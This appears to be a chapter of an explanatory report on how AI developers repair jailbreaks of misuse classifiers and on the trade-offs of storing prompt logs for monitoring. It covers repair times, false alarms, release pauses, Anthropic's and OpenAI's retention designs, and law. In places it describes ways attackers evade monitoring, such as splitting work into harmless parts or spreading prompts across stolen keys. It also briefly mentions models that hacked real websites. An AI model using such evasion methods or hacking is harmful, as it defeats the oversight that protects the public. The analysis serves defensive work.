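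Splitting the prompts by date makes the test harder and more realistic than splitting them at random. A red-teamer may send 40 versions of one prompt in an afternoon, changing a few words each time. A random split would put about 20 of them in the training data and 20 in the test, so the classifier could score well by recognising near-copies of prompts it had already seen. It might also learn from a technique invented in the last week and then be tested on attacks from the first week, whereas a real filter can learn only from past attacks. Splitting by date prevents the classifier from training on later attacks, although someone who worked both before and after the dividing date could still have used the same favourite tricks in both halves.

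Neither kind of split shows what happens when attackers respond to the repair. The people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old system and never encountered the new classifier. If they had, they would have seen that the usual trick no longer worked and tried something else. The altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' benchmark have the same limitation, because the researchers chose the alterations without looking at how the repaired filters behaved. They warn that attackers who know how rapid response works might design new attacks to exploit its weaknesses.

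In a test set of about 8,000 prompts, a success rate of 0.53% means that roughly 42 prompts still work after the repair. An attacker who finds one can study, vary and share it, and that attacker's later prompts could succeed at a rate far above 0.53%.

Some of the improvement may also have come from blocking more biology in general. On a set of very hard biology questions, the retrained classifier wrongly flagged 21.5%, up from 17.9%. Lowering the old classifier's threshold would also have stopped more attacks and caused more false alarms. To find out how much the new examples helped, Anthropic would need to compare the two classifiers at the same false-positive rate, as Peng and colleagues did with their filter. Stricter blocking alone probably can't explain a twentyfold reduction, but the published figures don't separate its effect from that of the new examples.

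Some evidence suggests that repairs can stop attacks other than the ones that prompted them. Anthropic cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that training on some categories of jailbreak can protect against categories not included in the training. In Anthropic's experience, many universal jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so repairing a known one may also stop undiscovered ones.

A fairer test would give the repaired system to the person who broke the old one and measure how long they took to break it again. Anthropic generally runs a similar test before deploying significant changes to its classifiers, a dedicated bug bounty on the new system in which participants can adapt to whatever they find.

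### From a new filter to a working repair

In 2025, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, but putting it into production could take days. The company expected that it could often fix a problem within one to ten days by adjusting its existing classifiers.

Some jailbreaks expose a design flaw, which can take weeks or months to fix. The disguised answers that led Cunningham and colleagues to replace their output classifier exposed such a flaw, and more training examples would probably have helped only a little.

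These estimates were optimistic. By February 2026, Anthropic had repaired every jailbreak from its bounty and outside red-teamers except the most recent, but the repairs had taken longer than it had hoped, and it didn't publish the times. The delay must have come from steps other than the half-hour of training, such as reproducing the jailbreak, redesigning the classifier or reducing false alarms.

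The repair also has to reach every place where people can use the model. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the versions hosted by Amazon and Google, to check that all three block the same content. These checks didn't prevent the gap on the contractor platforms.

Finally, the team adds the case to its permanent set of probes, so that a later update can't bring the jailbreak back unnoticed. The shop's staff should reserve some of their generated newsletters for these probes and keep them out of the training data.

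### What repairs cost ordinary users

Each repair can block some harmless users, who far outnumber attackers. If a repair wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of 10 million harmless conversations, it interrupts 10,000 of them, perhaps to stop 100 jailbreaks. Ten such repairs would interrupt up to 100,000. Interrupting that many may be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to protect a discount code.

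The damage falls mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles the attack. Anthropic's rise from 17.9% to 21.5% means the classifier would block about 36 more of every 1,000 hard biology questions, which a virologist might notice but most users never would. Similarly, the classifier that stops the technique in Amazon's report on Fable 5 mainly inconveniences programmers.

A team can limit this by generating harmless examples that look like the attack, as Anthropic proposed for advanced biology. For the shop, these would be real newsletters from customers who want help with their writing, not the shop's codes. The staff can also run the new filter over last month's conversations and read a sample of what it would have blocked. If most of the sample is harmless, such as gardening clubs announcing a plant sale, the filter isn't ready.

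Repairs that are too broad can also make the logs harder to interpret. A novelist whose harmless request gets blocked will probably reword it and try again. In the log, several refusals followed by a successful rewording look much like a search for a jailbreak.

Another solution is to exempt trusted users from the filter. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic mentions a large life sciences company that could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred exempt users elsewhere. These figures exclude people with US security clearances who use a government version of Claude. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who can show they need them, which leaves fewer unfiltered accounts for an attacker to steal. Exemptions help researchers whose employers can pass the vetting, but they do little for other people with legitimate questions,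 such as a student who wants to understand a virus.

### One day in five to ten

New jailbreaks will keep appearing, so it matters how much of the time attackers have one that works. In 2025, Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks for its biological and chemical safeguards would be publicly available on 10–20% of days or fewer. It counted a jailbreak as public if someone could easily find it with an internet search. If such jailbreaks were available far more often, the company thought it would very likely notice and could consider more burdensome repairs.

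The share of days depends on how often public jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If they don't overlap, the relationship is simple:

share of days = average time to repair ÷ average time between new jailbreaks

If each repair took ten days and a new jailbreak appeared every 50 days, a working jailbreak would be available one day in five. If a new one appeared every 100 days, that would fall to one day in ten. Halving the repair time would reduce availability as much as halving the rate of new jailbreaks.

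Anthropic revisited the estimate in February 2026. It hadn't published a measured share of days, but it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it launched the classifiers in May 2025. Its threat intelligence firms hadn't found any in private forums either, although Anthropic admits they may have failed to get into the right ones.

Nine months without a public jailbreak is good news, but it doesn't show that the share of days on which one is available is close to zero. If public jailbreaks appeared at random, on average once every three months, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in nine months. If each took ten days to repair, a public jailbreak would be available on about 11% of days. The record is therefore consistent with Anthropic's estimate and also with a much lower figure. The share also depends on repair time, and the slow private repairs suggest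 that public ones could also take longer. If two jailbreaks a year became public and each took a month to fix, attackers would have one on about 16% of days.

The estimate also provides little evidence about failures that don't involve a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it would be somewhat worse for its output classifiers to be down for a period while harmful questions got answers than for a jailbreak to be available for a period. For 11 months, people on its contractor platforms could use models without those classifiers. They weren't the general public, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but someone who counted only public jailbreaks would have recorded no failures that year.

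### Holding back new models

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive explained the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

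This doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers had become worse or that repairs had stopped working. A developer can tolerate an occasional jailbreak if attackers need the model's help for weeks and the repair arrives within days. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that rapid response suits harms that build up slowly but is a poor defence when one answer can do serious damage. A more capable model may need fewer questions to give the same help, so a ten-day repair that would interrupt a project with a weaker model could arrive after the attacker had finished.

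Holding back a model avoids that problem, since the public can't jailbreak a model without access to it. But it affects more legitimate users than any other safeguard, because everyone who would have used the new model has to wait. The passage Johnson quotes doesn't give a test the classifiers must pass or a date for ending the pause, so outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell.

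## Who should hold the logs, for how long, and who may read them?

Before June 2026, a business with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement could use Claude without Anthropic keeping its prompts or the answers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. To use either model, customers had to accept 30-day storage of all their prompts and outputs. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, this requirement overrode existing ZDR agreements. The terms for older models did not change.

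Anthropic argued that it needed the stored text to detect misuse spread across several requests. It later added that thieves had used credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to notice without a record of how the customer normally behaves. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

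Many customers accepted this argument but still couldn't easily comply. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what more than 100 of them told the company. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Even a bank that trusts Anthropic's reviewers might have no right to let them read a client's file. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also mentions concerns about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

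The rule caused a separate problem on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. InfoQ (2026) reported that some customers had turned on a setting that shared their data with the model's provider. Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models because of the US export controls. These customers were then sharing data for models they could no longer use. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now stores the traffic itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS doesn't pass the stored text to the models' developers.

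### Who can read the stored conversations?

In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* promised that employees could read a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Reviewers had to use tools that prevented them from copying, exporting or downloading the text. The current version is looser. It gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of a reason for human review, and it no longer mentions the restricted tools, though Anthropic may still use them.

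The 30-day limit has exceptions too. The June page allowed Anthropic to keep a conversation longer if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. The current page allows this for any conversation that the automated systems have flagged. Most flags on ordinary traffic are likely to be false alarms, so the change could affect many innocent customers. However, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the rule, still refers to a safety investigation.

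Some customers can get a record of each time a person at Anthropic views their content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that each entry gives the time, the team, a reason code and the message's identifier, but not the employee's name. An entry can take two business days to arrive, so a customer can use it to question a viewing afterwards but not to prevent it. Automated processing doesn't create an entry, so an empty record shows only that no person has looked. The service excludes consumer accounts, the business version of the Claude app and models that a cloud company operates.

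Eligible customers can also have Anthropic encrypt their stored conversations with a key that the customer controls. Withdrawing the key normally makes the text unreadable. If Anthropic preserves a conversation for an investigation, it re-encrypts it without using the customer's key, and the customer gets a record of this. Without this exception, a customer under investigation could destroy the evidence by withdrawing the key.

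### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems compare a customer's conversations without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

Suppose an engineer at a bank uses an OpenAI model to look for weaknesses in the bank's own payment software. The bank has ZDR, so the prompts and answers go into storage the bank controls. OpenAI's automated systems search related conversations there for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get past a refusal. If they find one, the bank gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

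The bank's staff can then look up the conversations and find out what the engineer was doing. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can choose to share the relevant text in an appeal. A customer that mainly wants secrecy may therefore have to reveal some of its conversations to show that it did nothing wrong.

OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with a key that its staff don't have. The monitoring software still has to read the text, so the customer has to trust that software to reveal nothing except the alert. The customer can partly check this through remote attestation, in which a sealed computer proves which program it is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali discusses this technique and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.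 Updates are difficult because the monitoring has to change as attackers change their methods, and the customer hasn't checked each new version.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It now lists Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing among its data controls and refers customers to an appendix of the white paper. Customers must provide the storage and meet further technical requirements.

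### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Customers can store the text in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

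The Stack points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. "Zero data retention" now means the provider keeps no copy, although the customer's account may contain a complete one. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storage and every time the monitoring system reads the data.

EFS reached its first customers in late November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that it was in public beta by 25 November. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft's service is due later. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its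 systems.

When EFS finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The report contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team has to find the text in its own storage.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | EFS with customer storage and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer | The customer |
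| Who holds the keys | Usually Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| What automated systems read | All traffic from the last 30 days | Related conversations | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the monitoring sends out | Flagged conversations, for possible review | Full alert to the customer, category and severity to OpenAI | Safety Case to the customer |
| Who investigates | Anthropic's reviewers, or AWS's on Bedrock | The customer | The customer |

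The two customer-held designs are very similar, but OpenAI describes its own role after an alert more clearly. Anthropic's announcement leaves out what the company learns from a flag and how a customer can appeal a suspension. On Bedrock, AWS may email the customer to ask about its use of a model, and can suspend access if the customer doesn't reply.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their internal business applications. For nearly three months, these customers had neither the 30 days of stored logs nor EFS, which was to replace them. Real-time classifiers still checked each request, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement if it saw misuse. On Bedrock, the temporary ZDR ends on 31 December 2026.

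Anthropic allowed this gap even though it had called stored logs necessary for detecting serious misuse. It may have thought a few months of reduced monitoring carried little risk with customers it knew. It also had commercial reasons. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

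### When "zero" isn't zero

Even with ZDR, OpenAI keeps some content. If its scanner flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, because US law requires it to report such material. Its servers may also hold encrypted calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours to save computing. When a request runs in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about ten minutes.

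A larger exception lets OpenAI withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It can do this in two ways. Under "Private Retention", it keeps text in encrypted logs on its own systems, and people review it only if the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", it may keep flagged text and have people read it, but only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

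This gives OpenAI a way to investigate a customer it suspects without keeping logs on everyone else. The written notice makes it less useful, because a malicious customer would learn when the logging starts and could move to another provider first. The notice may also show an honest customer that a promise it made to its own clients depends on OpenAI's permission. Before promising anyone ZDR, the bank could reduce that risk by checking whether it could switch to another model within the notice period.

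According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock blocks a request and returns an error if the customer has chosen to store nothing and the model requires storage. This keeps customers from sharing data by accident, but they can't use the model with that setting.

### What can a provider do with an alert it can't read?

Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers, and two of them are using its model for cyberattacks. The monitoring flags both, along with 5% of the other 998, which makes about 52 alerts, of which fewer than 4% are correct.

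If the provider's staff could read the conversations, they might clear most of the 50 innocent customers in a day or two. If they can see only a category and a severity, they can suspend all 52, ignore them all or ask each one for an explanation. Asking wouldn't help much, because a bank would say its engineer was testing its own software, and the two attackers would probably say much the same.

The provider can still use other evidence, such as payment details, the customer's history and how often the alerts recur. It can also refuse to accept an explanation without the text, but a dishonest customer could leave out the worst of it. To rule this out, the monitoring software could keep a hash of every exchange it flagged, and the provider could check the text it receives against those hashes.

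Without the text, the safeguards are also harder to repair. Rapid response, for example, needs at least one successful jailbreak to copy. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use EFS data to train models or classifiers. If someone at the bank invents a new jailbreak, the monitoring may catch it there, but Anthropic won't get the example it needs to protect other customers unless the bank chooses to send it. This may be the most serious drawback of customer-held logs, because businesses have little reason to volunteer embarrassing prompts. A provider could offer to pay for them, as in a bug bounty.

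Comparing activity across customers may also become harder. Someone might use stolen keys from ten businesses to send four variations of a prompt through each. A provider with all the logs could see the 40 attempts together, but monitoring each customer's storage separately would show only ten groups of four, each of which might look like an ordinary user rephrasing a question.

A provider that holds the text can also recheck it after learning of an earlier failure. Anthropic could check its unfiltered contractor exchanges only because the transcripts still existed. After a similar failure on ZDR traffic, the provider would have no text to search. With EFS, someone could rerun the monitoring on whatever remained in the customers' storage, if the customers' settings allowed it.

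### When the reviewer works for the customer

The bank's own staff are in some ways much better reviewers than the provider's. They can ask the engineer's manager whether the engineer had permission to test the payment software. Biasini couldn't tell from recovered logs whether one user was a paid security tester, but the user's employer could probably have answered that quickly. The bank can also discipline an employee, and it has a strong incentive to find out if a thief has its credentials.

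Those advantages disappear if the organisation itself is the attacker. The platform behind the blocked chikungunya application already routed its users' requests through a service with ZDR. If it had received a Safety Case and investigated its own alerts, it would probably have learned which requests triggered the monitoring and changed them to avoid detection.

Less extreme conflicts are probably more common. A sales director may not want to suspend the company's largest client over an alert, and a security team may hesitate to report its own head. Companies face these conflicts when they investigate fraud by employees, and they often have the reviewers report to someone outside the department under investigation. A provider could require a similar arrangement before it lets a customer review its own alerts.

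A customer also needs people to do the reviewing. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, presumably has a security team that works around the clock. Its head of information security praised EFS in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The garden shop has two people and a part-time bookkeeper. If a Safety Case arrives in the shop's storage in spring, when everyone is busy selling plants, it may go unread for months.

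It makes sense, then, for the arrangement to depend on the customer. A regulated bank with an established identity and its own investigators can reasonably hold its logs. A business that opened an account last week, or one that resells access to people it can't identify, is a much weaker candidate. Both companies already limit these options to customers they approve, although neither has published its full criteria.

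### Breaches and confidential work

A provider that stores logs for 1,000 companies is an attractive target. Suppose it has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, and each company would have a 2% chance if it stored its own logs. The expected number of companies whose logs leak in a year is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 if the provider stores the logs and 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 if the companies do.

In this example, customer storage doubles the expected number of leaks because the customers are worse at security. But in a typical year it would lead to about 20 companies each having their own logs stolen, while a breach at the provider could expose the logs of all 1,000 at once. Society may reasonably prefer the smaller, separate breaches, especially if the 1,000 include most of the country's large banks. The customers' cloud accounts also tend to hold the same documents that employees paste into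 prompts, so a thief who broke into one would gain less from the logs.

Storing logs outside the company also discourages people from using AI for confidential work. One firm quoted in Anthropic's announcement says EFS lets it use AI in highly sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose the quote, so we can't infer from it how many firms had held back. But it does show that retention can keep firms from using AI for legitimate work, which therefore never appears in the logs.

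### The case for keeping nothing

Once a conversation is deleted, nobody can steal or misuse it. Any design that keeps the logs depends on promises about who will read them, and those promises can change, as the wording of Anthropic's access rules did between June and November.

Ordinary users' logs are also more useful against some kinds of misuse than others. They seem to have contributed little to Anthropic's repairs against biological and chemical misuse, which relied on its bug bounty and outside red-teamers. On that evidence, a company could delete all its ordinary users' logs and lose few of the examples that led to repairs against biological misuse.

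The case for keeping logs is stronger for cyberattacks, because they are more common and attackers often split them into parts that look harmless. Old records also helped Anthropic discover that its own models had hacked real websites.

Even there, a provider may not need all the text. If an attacker sends hundreds of variations of one prompt, a count of flags for each account could reveal the attack even after the provider had deleted the text. Gogia points out that security companies have long used derived signals of this kind. But a count can't reveal a project whose parts never trigger the classifier. To find one, the provider needs either the text or a detailed summary of it, which can be nearly as private as the original.

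Some services keep only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS does this for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, storing flagged traffic for up to 30 days, but it stores all traffic for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If a classifier flags 0.1% of 10 million conversations, a service that keeps only flagged traffic stores 10,000 of them. The flagged traffic would include the customer's blunt requests for FERN15, which the shop's assistant refused, but probably not the half-finished newsletter that the customer used to get the code.

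Deleting all logs is therefore easiest to justify for models that can't do much harm, and for customers who have strong confidentiality duties and are unlikely to attract attackers, but harder to justify for a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

### Are 30 days enough?

Analysts can connect two requests only if both are still in the log. If the log is a rolling 30-day window, an attacker who sends one part of a project every five weeks will never have two parts in it at once. Few attackers are that patient, and those who are would need most of a year to send ten parts.

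When logs are deleted after a fixed period, an investigation that starts later has fewer of the relevant records to search. In the earlier example, the garden shop found leaks going back 11 weeks, but a 30-day log would have contained only the last four weeks. If Anthropic had deleted its contractor transcripts after 30 days, it could have searched only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges, assuming steady traffic.

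The privacy risk grows in proportion to how long a company keeps its logs. A company that receives 10 million conversations a month could expose about 10 million in a breach with a 30-day limit and 120 million with a one-year limit. Each extra month of logs probably helps catch fewer additional attacks, since most repeated attempts happen within hours or days. Anthropic's announcement says only that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period", without comparing 30 days with ten or 90. To help find out how long is needed, Anthropic's staff could take the misuse they have already found in consumer accounts and count how much of it their monitoring would have caught with shorter limits.

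### Consumers have fewer choices

People with ordinary accounts can't ask for zero data retention (ZDR). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's new system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR. Anthropic's June rule left consumers' terms unchanged because the company already kept their conversations. OpenAI tells its European users that, to prevent misuse, it may monitor anything they submit.

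Companies have some good reasons for treating consumers differently. Anyone with an email address can open an account, and there is no employer to investigate an alert. Iranian malware developers and Russian propagandists have used ordinary accounts. If consumers could store their own logs, an attacker could delete them.

But consumers also type some of the most private material, such as questions about an illness, a debt or a violent partner. Someone who worries about who might read the conversation may leave out the most important detail or not ask at all. A bank that dislikes the terms can negotiate, and 100 banks and other companies got them changed, while an individual can accept them, use another service or run a weaker model at home.

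Providers could at least show consumers a record of when people have read their logs. Anthropic already produces one for some businesses, and a person who had asked about a violent partner might value it more than a bank does. Providers would have to delay the record during active investigations, since an immediate notice would warn real attackers.

### What the law requires

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its stated purpose requires. The law sets no number of days for prompt logs. A company that stores them for 30 days to detect misuse has to be able to justify that period, and would find it harder to justify keeping them for years in case they become useful. This duty still applies if the logs move into the customer's cloud account. A bank that holds its own logs, for example, has to set a deletion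 date and answer requests from people whose details appear in them.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding whether a person gets a loan. The garden shop's assistant wouldn't count as high-risk, and neither would most chatbots.

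These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act requires records that help identify risks and monitor the system, but these records needn't include the full text of every prompt. A bank could therefore use a model with ZDR to assess loans and meet the requirement with its own event log.

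Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. The order covered conversations that users on free and paid consumer plans had deleted, along with the traffic of ordinary API customers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026, a district judge upheld a further order to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

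The preservation order didn't affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had stored none of their conversations. A customer that keeps its own logs under one of the new arrangements has less protection, because a court can order it to preserve them even if OpenAI or Anthropic has nothing to hand over.
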